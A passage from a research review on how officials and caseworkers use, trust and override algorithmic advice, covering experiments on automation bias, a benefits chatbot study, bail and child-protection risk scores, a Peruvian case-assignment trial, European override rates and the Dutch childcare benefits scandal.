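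The conclusion that officers *follow* advice that confirms their judgement rests on indirect evidence. Selten and colleagues report how much officers trusted each version of the advice, but not how often they acted on each. They show separately that officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but in their regression an extra 0.38 points of trust goes with a rise of only about two percentage points in the chance of following.

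A calculation from the published results suggests that the officers were more open to contradiction than the article's title implies. Based on the regression, they followed about 170 of the 294 recommendations. Only 132 recommendations were for the place they expected, so even if the officers followed all of those, they also followed about 38 of the other 162 (23%). Their trust in the unexpected recommendations was also above the midpoint of the scale.

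Selten and colleagues had some officers decide without a recommendation, but left them out of the analysis because their answers did not bear on any of the registered hypotheses. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether an officer who went to the motorway when the AI recommended it followed the AI or would have gone there anyway.

Whether the pattern is a bias is also debatable. An officer with good reason to expect robbers on the motorway should be more suspicious of a system that sends her elsewhere, since the disagreement is some evidence that the system is wrong. She is biased only if she gives her own view more weight than its accuracy deserves. The vignettes can't show that, because the robbers were fictional and so neither location was correct.

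Selten and colleagues draw two practical lessons that hold whether or not the officers were biased. Officers can correct a faulty recommendation that seems odd to them, but they are unlikely to correct one that repeats their own mistake. And if an agency removes bias from its software, staff may distrust the improved recommendations because these differ from what they expect.

### Cadets who answered before seeing the advice

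*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used a task with a right answer and had participants commit to an answer before receiving any advice. Researchers can therefore see when people abandon a correct judgement for a machine's wrong one.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture. They then saw an AI's or a human analyst's classification, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their own. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022. They chose people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, to resemble the cadets.

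The main results come from the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and members of the public in 18.2%. These rates understate how readily people gave up a right answer, because they include people whose first answer was already wrong. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were about as accurate, cadets who started with the right answer abandoned it in roughly 11% of cases, and members of the public in roughly 35%.

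By the measure that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc prefer, the same people showed no clear automation bias, since neither group switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. Cadets paid more attention to whether the adviser had been well tested, and switched nearly twice as often when they read that it had been tested extensively as when they read that testing was still going on. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description did not indicate whether the advice was right, which was random either way. An agency whose staff respond to such descriptions needs to make sure that the descriptions are true.

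The comparison is less informative about aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. But the totals behind this figure equal the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. If those rounds were counted, a cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept her answer would be classed as averse, so the 45% can't be read as a rate of aversion.

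It is also unclear why the cadets had a lower error rate. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their analysis gives this idea little support. In it, being a cadet predicted whether participants would follow wrong advice, but their knowledge and experience of AI, trust in it, practice scores, age and sex did not. The cadets also differed from the public sample in nationality, and they answered three years later, for a small amount of course credit. Any of these differences, or the way the academy selects its students, could have contributed.

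### Wrong suggestions from a chatbot

In the Dutch and American vignettes, the machine's advice was a score, a place on a map or a one-word classification. Staff now also use chatbots built on large language models, which answer questions in fluent prose. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured how chatbots' wrong answers affect caseworkers.

The 125 participants worked for nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, helping people apply for benefits. They were not officials and did not decide claims. They dealt with a dozen or more programmes, so they knew the rules of each less well than an agency's own staff would. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the American food benefit programme, such as whether a client may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Gosciak and colleagues based the questions on mistakes that agencies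 often make, and auditors of SNAP cases verified the correct answers. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up.

A control group of 31 caseworkers answered the questions without suggestions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each one. The researchers had prepared right and wrong suggestions so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%. The table shows how often caseworkers correctly answered the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion.

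| Questions | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75% | 30% | 85% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 22% | 79% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 13% | 68% |
| All 35 | 38% | 18.5% | 73% |

Wrong suggestions cut caseworkers' accuracy from 38% to 18.5%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, which most caseworkers would have answered correctly on their own, though there were only four of these. The 18.5% may understate how often caseworkers noticed a mistake, because someone who rejected a wrong suggestion could still choose another wrong option.

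The same caseworkers also rejected good advice, getting 27% of questions wrong even when the right answer was on the screen. At these rates, caseworkers using a chatbot that is right on 80% of questions would get 62% right, compared with 38% on their own. An agency that compares staff with and without the chatbot would call this a success, even though staff who were expected to correct the chatbot would introduce more errors than they removed.

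In an experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers' average accuracy across the whole test was 49% without chatbot suggestions, 57% with the least accurate chatbots and 76% with chatbots that were at least 96% accurate. They call the gap between the caseworkers' accuracy and that of the best chatbots an "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust. Even when every suggestion was right, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

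More trust would not solve the problem, though, because caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, which signal detection theory calls a lack of sensitivity. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04). They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it did not detectably depend on its quality. Telling them to trust it more would improve results with an excellent chatbot and worsen them with a poor one.

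Years of experience made little difference to accuracy. Caseworkers with suggestions took almost as long per question as those without (a median of about 37 seconds, compared with 38), although they spent some of that time reading the suggestion. The errors may therefore have had less to do with laziness than with not knowing the rules well enough to contradict a confident answer. An official who works with SNAP every day might do better, but this experiment can't show by how much.

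The accuracy levels in the experiment were realistic. Nava, the company whose caseworker chatbot inspired the study, says that its product uses vetted sources, gives citations and has guardrails against invented answers. Gosciak and colleagues, one of whom works at Nava, tested the chatbot on 89 of the questions. It answered 85% correctly as multiple choice and 76% in free text. In Vals AI's *public benefits bench*, a separate test of 459 questions about SNAP, the best current model scored about 77%.

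### From vignettes to daily work

Vignettes are useful for isolating a cause. An agency's records seldom contain two files that differ only in the claimant's surname, or two identical scores where only one came from a consultant. An experimenter can create such pairs and randomly assign which version each official sees. A well-run vignette study is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a feature of the advice can change decisions.

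It is a much poorer guide to how often officials will follow bad advice at work, because that seems to depend on how hard the advice is to check. People who had the contrary evidence in the same table as the score mostly used that evidence. People who had a few seconds to study an aircraft abandoned more of their correct answers, and caseworkers who had to rely on their memory of the rules abandoned about half of theirs. The participants and tasks differed too, and no single experiment has tested this pattern. It is consistent with Hondrich and Ruschemeier's argument that review depends on how far the reviewer can verify the output.

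Benefits work falls between the Dutch experiments with teachers and the chatbot experiment. The tenant's caseworker can look up a rule, which Gosciak and colleagues asked their participants not to do, but she doesn't see the employer's letter next to the software's figure. The Dutch experiments therefore probably understate how often a busy caseworker would accept a wrong recommendation, and the chatbot experiment may overstate it.

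Errors were also far more common in the vignettes than they should be in an agency. Every participant in the teacher experiments faced a contradiction, and the aircraft advice was wrong about half the time. Research on inspectors suggests that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If so, officials who use software that is wrong in 5% of cases would catch a smaller share of its mistakes than these participants did.

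In their first two studies, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc excluded participants who failed an attention check or finished in under three minutes. Gosciak and colleagues kept the 37% of caseworkers who failed theirs, reasoning that caseworkers also face competing demands on their attention at work. Excluding inattentive participants gives a cleaner test of how people weigh advice they have read, but keeping them is better for predicting what happens to claimants, since tired and distracted staff handle files too.

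The experiments differed in how closely the task matched the participants' jobs. The police officers dealt with a situation they had trained for, and on average rated their ability to relate to the scenarios at 5.2 out of 7. The Dutch civil servants made a staffing decision for a school, whatever their own work was. Their answers may reflect a general attitude to algorithms, but a tax inspector who ignores a score for teachers could still depend on the risk scores she uses every day.

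Officials' dependence on an algorithm might take months to develop. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that automation bias is best documented where people have long used reliable systems, as do Selten and colleagues, and both teams call for research on repeated use. Officials may be at their most sceptical when they encounter an unfamiliar algorithm only once, in a survey.

Repeated use can also reduce reliance. In the chatbot experiment, a suggestion appeared with every question whether or not the caseworker wanted one. Caseworkers in Los Angeles could also use Nava's chatbot in their daily work during a 14-week pilot. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's summary of the evaluation, reports that they tended to use it less over time.

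## Field trials and override records from working agencies

Nobody plants errors in an agency's software for research, so researchers studying how officials use it need an event that changed the software's advice in some cases but not others, such as a new law, a software fault or a lottery. Without such an event, they have only the agency's own count of how often staff overrode the software.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

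After an arrest in Kentucky, an elected judge decides on what terms the defendant can leave jail before trial, including whether he must put up money. The judge discusses the case by phone with a pretrial officer, who can report a risk level of low, moderate or high. The level comes from a points score based on factors such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. In June 2011 a new state law required judges to consider the risk level. It also introduced a recommendation not to demand money from low- and moderate-risk defendants, which judges could reject.

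The economist Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that releases rose after the reform, then fell back as judges returned to their old habits. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Judges could already get the risk levels before the law took effect in June 2011, but the recommendation was new and applied only to scores below 14. Albright therefore compared the change in decisions below that cutoff with the change above it, using about 142,000 cases. Before the law, judges set no money bail in about 31% of cases. The recommendation raised the rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 10 to 15 percentage points. Just below the cutoff, the increase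 was 7.6 points, or 6.2 after adjusting for judges who had not consulted the risk level until the law required it.

Judges followed the recommendation even when it gave them no new information about the defendant. A judge can easily see that someone arrested for a misdemeanour with no risk factors is low-risk, and judges already released 66% of these defendants without money bail. With the recommendation, that rate rose by another 14 or 15 percentage points.

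Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shields judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the judge can point to the recommendation, and the legislature takes some of the criticism. A judge can therefore follow the recommendation without overrating the software. But Albright infers this motive from the pattern of decisions, which might look much the same if judges had taken the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted.

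White defendants benefited more than Black defendants with the same scores. The recommendation raised the rate of bail without money by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, the two groups' rates were almost equal, at 31.2% and 29.8%. If judges had always followed the recommendation afterwards, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get bail without money, because they had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so most of it came from judges departing from the recommendation.

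This looks like selective adherence, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's study as consistent with it. Albright's results weaken that reading. Among defendants before the same judge, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrinks by three-quarters, to about two points, and is no longer statistically significant. Most of the difference arose because judges who saw a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the judge's response was, on average, 4.1 points smaller.

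Albright suggests that a recommendation gives judges less political cover in racially mixed counties. That is possible, but the relationship is not statistically significant after controlling for whether a county is rural. Whatever the cause, an agency that checks each official separately for selective adherence could miss this kind of disparity, because every caseworker might treat all her claimants alike while offices in different towns follow the software to different degrees.

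### Whether the judges were right to override

Albright's results describe what judges did, but it is harder to find out whether the judges were right. Court records show whether a released defendant reoffended or missed a court date. When a judge rejects a recommendation to release and the defendant stays in jail, nobody learns whether he would have done either.

One way around this is to compare judges who usually follow the recommendations with judges who seldom do. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that the first group released more than three times as many defendants, with no difference in recidivism. This suggests that the second group's overrides jailed many people without preventing any measurable crime, if the two groups of judges dealt with similar defendants. RAND also found that racial disparities in detention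 fell as judges followed the recommendations more often. This is consistent with the results from Kentucky, where departures from the recommendation produced most of the gap.

A high override rate does not show that officials review cases carefully. *Judging Risk* describes a cash bail case from Harris County, Texas, in which a federal judge found that local judges had departed from the pretrial service's release recommendations up to 66% of the time. An appeals court agreed that the county's system violated due process because individual bail decisions were arbitrary in practice.

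A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a firmer comparison because chance determined whether a judge saw a tool's risk scores and recommendation in each case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues reported in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024) that the tool did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and that following the tool alone would have produced worse decisions. This result favours a judge who didn't always defer to the tool, whereas RAND's comparison favours judges who defer. Both results could be correct because the tools and courts differed, but an agency can't infer from either one whether its own staff should defer more or less.

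### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The county cannot investigate them all, and investigations burden families, so call workers decide which reports to "screen in" for investigation. They already had direct access to records on the family's criminal history, use of public services and earlier contact with child protection. But the records contained hundreds of data elements, and workers had little time to make sense of them.

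In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that turns these records into a score from 1 to 20. One statistical model predicts whether a child will be removed from home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. The call worker sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the report. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the worker can still screen the report out if a supervisor approves.

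The county later discovered that live database queries had been returning zeros for certain entries, so a family with a long record could have been scored as if part of that record didn't exist. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with the scores the tool should have shown. Most were the same or close, but some errors were large enough to put a report on the wrong side of the mandatory threshold. Call workers had clearly changed their decisions after the tool arrived, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

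These results are more encouraging than most of the laboratory evidence, partly because the worker could check the score against other information. She had heard the call, and although the fault had corrupted the score, she could still consult the underlying records.

Workers could produce this pattern without noticing the errors. A worker who never looks at the score might screen in 70% of reports about families who are really high-risk and 40% of the rest. She would then appear to follow the tool 70% of the time when it correctly gives a family a high score, and 40% of the time when it wrongly gives one. Her record would suggest that she recognises the tool's errors, although she doesn't know it made any. Decisions changed after August 2016, so not all the workers can have ignored the score, but part of the difference may still reflect judgements they would have reached without it.

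The worker's reasons matter to an agency that plans to save time by hiding the original records and showing only the score, even if they hardly matter to the families as long as the decision is right. Without the records, workers could no longer judge cases independently.

In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differed from what the tool would have calculated with the right data. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction about a particular family. A worker can also be right to override an accurate score because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, she must also consider the allegation itself, recent investigations and the resources available. If investigators visited the family last week, for example, she may be right to screen out a report with an accurate high score. The earlier arithmetic of catch rates and false overrides assumes that the tool and the reviewer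 are assessing the same thing, so it doesn't fully apply to Allegheny.

A similar accident occurred with Maryland's sentencing recommendations, although people had made the errors there. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research in which judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high but, for violent offences, were more inclined to follow those that were mistakenly too low. A court administrator who examined only the excessive recommendations would have overestimated how well judges corrected errors.

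In a later study of Allegheny, published in 2022, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that the tool alone would have screened in Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the rate for white children, and that workers' decisions reduced this gap to 9 points. In Kentucky, departures from the machine's advice had widened a racial gap. Neither result establishes which decisions were correct, since a smaller gap could come from investigating the wrong families in more equal numbers. But together they give good reason not to expect human discretion to consistently widen or narrow disparities.

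Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents and the research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require. Allegheny's call workers are a partial exception. Their record supports human review where the reviewer has independent access to the evidence and a practical way to disagree, but many of these policies assume that human review works much more widely.

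### Removing the managers in Peru

While the American studies concern people who receive a machine's advice, Peru's environmental enforcement agency tested what happens when a machine takes over a human step completely. Managers in the unit that prosecutes polluting firms assigned cases to legal analysts, and in 2023 the agency let an algorithm do this for some of the staff.

The agency had a backlog, strict legal deadlines and dozens of temporary recruits. Its algorithm randomly divided the cases among the analysts 100 times, as evenly as possible each time. For each allocation, it calculated which cases each analyst could fit in and when she was expected to finish them. The agency then used the allocation with the most cases expected to be finished by the end of December.

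Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, report results for 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. A random draw gave 56 analysts lists of cases assigned by an algorithm and the other 39 lists assigned by managers. Separately, some cases on both kinds of list showed suggested completion dates. Before any adjustment, analysts finished 44% of the manager-assigned cases on time and 38% of the algorithm-assigned cases.

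| Change | Effect on timely completion, allowing only for economic sector | Effect after also allowing for case and analyst characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm assigns cases instead of a manager | −4.3 points (standard error 4.5) | −5.0 points (standard error 2.6) |
| Case shows suggested completion dates | +3.9 points (standard error 3.2) | +4.4 points (standard error 2.4) |

Automation cut timely completion by 5 points, and suggested dates raised it by about 4. Both estimates are uncertain. With a margin of error of roughly twice the standard error, the first is compatible with anything from a loss of 10 points to no effect. In a test that reshuffled the analysts between the two groups 1,000 times, an effect at least this large appeared by chance about 7% of the time.

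Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the loss to what managers knew about their analysts that was not in the algorithm's data, such as whether an analyst writes well, understands the mining rules and copes with deadlines. When managers assigned the cases, an experienced analyst's case was 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than a less experienced colleague's, compared with only 3 points under the algorithm. The fall in timely completion also seems to have come mostly from complex cases.

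This explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it has gaps. The extra loss on complex cases is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and is not significant in another version of the analysis. In the main results, experienced analysts were no more likely than others to finish on time after the two researchers controlled for other differences. The explanation assumes that experience helps with complex cases in particular, which they did not test directly.

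The design may also have made the managers' results look better than they normally would. The managers had fewer analysts to consider than usual and could take more care over each. The agency also cancelled some lists before the trial started, leaving 39 of the managers' original 46 lists but 56 of the algorithm's 58. The remaining groups looked similar on the characteristics that Ferreira and Cermeño León checked, but those didn't include the kind of information that managers are supposed to have.

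Suggested dates often appeal more than algorithmic assignment because they seem to help officials without replacing anybody. In the manager-assigned group, analysts were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish a case on time if it showed a date. In the algorithm group the benefit was close to zero, although the difference between the groups was well within the margin of error. Analysts may have finished the dated cases on time by putting off the undated ones. The best test of this comes from the algorithm group, where analysts were randomly assigned to see dates on either half or all of their cases. Those who saw dates on all their cases did not finish detectably more work.

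A benefits office may also depend on human judgement when it assigns cases. Nobody in Peru thought of case assignment as a safeguard, and no law on automated decisions would have treated it as one. If software shares out claims evenly, the tenant's file might go to a recruit who has never seen a redundancy payment, when a team leader would have given it to someone who had. The recruit would still review the software's recommendation as the rules require, but would do it less well.

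The trial didn't test that kind of review, because no manager could correct the algorithm's lists. Ferreira and Cermeño León note that an algorithm with a manager's override might have done better. They cite research in which discretion helped, including environmental inspections in India and the selection of tax audits in Senegal, but also settings such as cash transfers, where limiting discretion can curb favouritism. A human step is worth keeping if the person adds information that the software lacks, but removing it may be an improvement if the person mainly uses it to favour friends.

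### Override records from Poland and Spain

Most public systems have never had a trial. The public usually learns only a single percentage about human review, and three European figures are cited often. They cover different years, count different things and are mostly reported second-hand, so they are better treated as rough magnitudes than as exact rates.

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. A computer calculated the profile from personal data and an interview, and the job-centre clerk could change it. Clerks did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the commonly cited figure. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal objected that the rules on what data the system used should be set by statute, and the government abandoned profiling the following year.

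Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. A police officer answers a set of questions, the software assigns a risk level, and that level determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers reportedly keep the software's level about 95% of the time. They can raise it but can't lower it, a deliberate choice to guard against underestimates more than overestimates. The overrides, about 5% of cases, are therefore no evidence of how officers would handle ratings that are too high. The interior ministry introduced a revised version in 2025, so the earlier 95% figure may not describe current practice.

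RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalonia's prisons, estimates risks such as a prisoner reoffending or breaking the conditions of his release. Prison professionals supply the information and can disagree with the result, which they have reportedly done in 3.2% of cases. The result is then used in decisions about leave and parole.

A low override rate could mean that staff don't look, that they have doubts but no time to write a justification, or that the software is usually right. Commentators often quote such rates as proof that human review is a formality, but none of the three percentages comes from having someone else decide the same cases afresh, so none of them shows who was right. As the earlier model showed, reviewers with identical rates can improve or worsen the results.

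An override rate is still worth something if an auditor can add one more fact. A reviewer cannot correct an error without overriding the machine, so the share of errors she catches can't be higher than

$$\frac{\text{override rate}}{\text{machine's error rate}}.$$

If an independent check of a random sample found 5% of the Polish profiles to be wrong, the clerks would have caught at most 0.58 of every 5 errors, or about 12%, even if all their changes were justified. If only 0.5% of profiles were wrong, the same records would be compatible with clerks who caught every error. Settling the dispute about the 0.58% therefore requires an error rate, which that figure doesn't include. An agency could estimate one in a few weeks with some experienced staff.

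If a reviewer's override rate is well above the error rate, many of her overrides were unnecessary. She may still have missed every error, because all of her overrides could have been of correct decisions.

### Questions that need a trial

With better records, an agency could learn a lot without an experiment. It could compare offices, identify caseworkers who approve long files within seconds, and see whether overrides stop when a supervisor has to approve them. It could estimate catch rates and false override rates by deciding a random sample of cases again. But it could not learn what the same caseworkers would have decided without seeing the recommendation, so it could not tell whether the software had improved their decisions or they had corrected its errors.

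That requires choosing at random who sees the advice. In a trial, the benefits agency might withhold the software's income figure from one in ten claims, chosen at random, and have caseworkers work out the income themselves. Experienced staff would then establish the correct income for every claim, without knowing which ones had come with a figure. The agency could compare the caseworkers alone, the caseworkers with the software, and the software alone. It could also require a supervisor's approval for a random subset of overrides, to find out how many more errors staff miss when approval is required. Researchers can't measure this from Allegheny's records, because supervisors had to approve overrides only for families with the highest scores.

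Green argues that agencies should have to show that evidence supports the human oversight they propose before they adopt an algorithm. A limited trial could provide that evidence, but override records can't, because they don't exist until the system is running.

The main obstacle is sample size. If caseworkers alone get 5% of claims wrong and the agency wants a good chance of detecting an improvement to 4%, it needs roughly 6,700 claims in each group, all with reliably known correct answers. The Peruvian trial had 1,405 cases, and because each analyst handled about 15 of them, it provided less information than 1,405 independent decisions would have. A national benefits agency processes enough claims to run a much larger trial, but a prison service or county hotline often has too few cases and may have to pool them with other agencies' cases or accept a less certain answer.

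## Caseworkers' accounts and official inquiries into failures

Override records show what an official decided but not why. Some researchers have therefore asked caseworkers how they use their tools and, in one Colorado county, recorded caseworkers' meetings. The caseworkers expressed plenty of scepticism about the tools and very little deference to them. Inquiries into the worst failures of automated government seem to describe much less sceptical officials, because hundreds of thousands of claimants received wrong demands before anyone stopped the letters.

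### What social workers told an interviewer

Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services about three tools, one American and two British. Two of the tools used AI, and the third applied fixed rules. Each interview took about an hour and included three invented cases for the practitioner to talk through.

Nine of the 13 combined the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". They might change a decision because of it, but not always. Five ignored it and one deferred to it, with two people fitting two categories. Some of the nine used their tools to decide which cases to take first, and one treated the tool like an experienced colleague's advice. Another, after deciding that a report needed no response, would reread it if the score turned out to be 20.

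Snow found five conditions that were common among the nine and mostly absent among those who ignored the tool:

- They understood what data the tool used and what it predicted.
- They accepted that human judgement has limits.
- They thought the tool helped them do a better job.
- They could suggest changes to it.
- Its results mostly matched what they expected.

Two practitioners who used the same tool, with the same out-of-date records, illustrate the fourth condition. One visited a school to discuss a child the tool had flagged as high-risk, and learned there that the child had died. She complained repeatedly about old data, saw no improvement and stopped relying on the tool. Her colleague joined a pilot project to update the data and kept using the tool.

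Thirteen interviews can't show that these conditions cause anything. A practitioner who has decided a tool is useless has little reason to learn where its data come from, so poor understanding may result from ignoring the tool. The fifth condition is also a bad reason to trust a tool, as Snow acknowledges, because a tool that only repeats a practitioner's expectations can't correct them.

Some of what Snow counts as aversion among people who ignored the tool is good practice. One practitioner said that if a colleague was worried about a child's school attendance, she would phone the school even if the tool put attendance at 100%. She would be checking a record against an independent source, which is what an agency wants from a reviewer.

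Snow also found signs of bias in seven of the nine practitioners who combined the tool with their own judgement, and some of that evidence is debatable too. In one invented case, the tool rated a boy low-risk a week after the practitioner's team had wrongly closed an almost identical case in which the child was being abused. Several practitioners said they would be more cautious this time. Snow interprets this as recall bias, the pull of a vivid memory, but concedes she can't rule out rational updating. A practitioner who has just learned that such a case can hide abuse has some reason to trust a low rating less.

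The one practitioner who deferred to the tool had said early in the interview that even five warning flags would not guide her decision. Snow then described a child whom the practitioner knew and had no concerns about, but for whom the tool showed five flags, and the practitioner said she would investigate immediately. Snow suspects that this was caution more than automation bias, and thinks it would be clearer deference if someone dropped her own concern about a child because of a low score, which nobody did.

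The practitioners also had reasons to describe themselves as independent of the tool. At least one agency's managers had told staff not to base decisions solely on it, so its staff knew the approved answer. The tools' designers arranged the interviews. Staff at two of the four sites had not yet used the tool in daily work, so their answers were hypothetical.

### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

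In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 caseworker meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, so their evidence of what was said doesn't rely on caseworkers' memories. Teams discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment, spending about 12 minutes on each, and had to recommend either an investigation or no further action.

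The team could see a score from 1 to 20 for some of the reports, chosen by lottery. The score predicted the child's risk of being removed from home within two years, based on 460 facts from child-welfare and benefits records. The caseworkers read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a view before they opened the score.

When the score supported their decision, caseworkers said so and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which a team questioned such a score. Mid-range scores such as 8 or 12 frustrated caseworkers, who had to choose between two options and found that these scores didn't point to either. One called 12 "a very neutral number for me".

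The screen also showed how often children with each score were later removed from home. A team could have used these rates to set a threshold, but nobody in the transcripts did. The chance of removal rose from less than 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20, so most children stayed at home even at the top of the scale.

When the score differed from their own judgment, caseworkers looked for flaws in it. They argued that it gave too much weight to a family's past or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. One team recommended no action on a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them.

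Several of these objections were sound. The tool did not use the new report, as the caseworkers had learned in their three-hour training. But this limitation also applied when the score agreed with them, and nobody mentioned it in those cases. This is selective adherence, even if no stereotype is involved. Some objections were mistaken: caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool had no access to criminal records.

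Only two decisions changed, both towards more scrutiny. In one case, a team had decided against investigating alleged physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team changed its mind. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to contact colleagues already handling an open case about the child, so that someone would talk to the family about the new allegation. Another team decided not to investigate but worried that a supervisor might reverse the decision "because of the score".

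Eiermann and colleagues also found no association between higher scores and more investigations, which they took as confirmation that the scores rarely made anyone reconsider. Their estimate is too imprecise to support this strongly. Given the margin of error, a score ten points higher could have raised the odds of an investigation by about 80% or cut them by about 60%. An association wouldn't have proved influence either, because a team that never saw the score would still have read much of the family history used to calculate it.

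The caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful, but the order of the steps probably mattered more. Like the security professionals in the laboratory experiments, they had formed a judgement before they saw the machine's advice. They had also decided as a group, and a group that has just agreed on a decision may defend it harder than one person would. The transcripts might be quite different in a county that put the score at the top of the file.

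### The trial behind the transcripts

The recordings came from a randomised trial. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) describes how an administrator used an online randomiser each morning to decide which teams would see scores. The other teams worked as usual. The Centre had built the tool with the county, and researchers at Cornell University evaluated it independently. The trial began in February 2019 and was due to last a year, according to the Centre's *Douglas County Decision Aid*.

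The effect was small. Eiermann and colleagues report that teams with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to leave low-risk ones alone. This fits the transcripts, in which both changes of mind followed a high score. The transcripts contain only what people said aloud, but if the scores had strongly influenced caseworkers who never mentioned it, the decisions of teams with and without scores should have differed more.

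A review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports two more findings from the same research team's work in Colorado. Staff relied less on the algorithm when they had better information from other sources, and the tool cut the time per report by about 5%. Allegheny uses a similar tool and has an interest in presenting such tools favourably, but neither finding makes the tool look especially good.

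The trial can't establish whether the extra investigations were beneficial. A visit to a family with a high score may protect a child, or it may frighten a safe family. Later removals would be an imperfect measure of the benefit, because the tool predicts removal from home, which an agency and a court decide.

### When disagreeing takes extra work

Call workers in Allegheny County gave a more mixed account than those in Douglas County. In interviews summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, some said they felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They also knew little about how it worked. Some reran the algorithm with slightly different data to see what would change.

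The two counties gave their tools different amounts of control over decisions. Douglas County's designers specified that the tool never overrides clinical judgement, and a team could set a score aside simply by saying so. In Allegheny, if the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the call worker now sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. The default is no investigation when the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven. A supervisor still has to approve any departure from these defaults.

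In the tool's early period, supervisors approved overrides of about a quarter of the mandatory investigations, so the pressure that call workers described didn't produce compliance in every case. But that figure includes only the cases in which somebody made the effort to override the default. It can't show how many call workers disagreed with the default and let it stand.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

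The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare and reclaimed the money if it decided that they hadn't qualified. A self-learning model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked the riskiest ones by hand. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe the model's use of nationality, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 to be unlawful and discriminatory.

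Officials nominally reviewed every file that the model sent for checking, but they got no explanation of the score, as Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). They knew that the model had flagged a family as suspicious, but couldn't tell whether nationality had contributed to the score and so couldn't correct for it. They could only look for something wrong, and a year's worth of childcare contracts and invoices often contains a mistake.

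The Dutch tax authority applied the law so strictly that a small mistake could ruin a family. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the entire year's allowance. If she had received €10,000 and was €200 short on her own share, she might have to repay all €10,000. The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal condemned this all-or-nothing practice in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020). The highest administrative court had upheld the practice until October 2019.

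An official who read a flagged file carefully, found the missing €200 and demanded the full €10,000 was therefore applying the law as the courts then understood it. She showed no automation bias, and if she had read more carefully, she would only have found more missing receipts.

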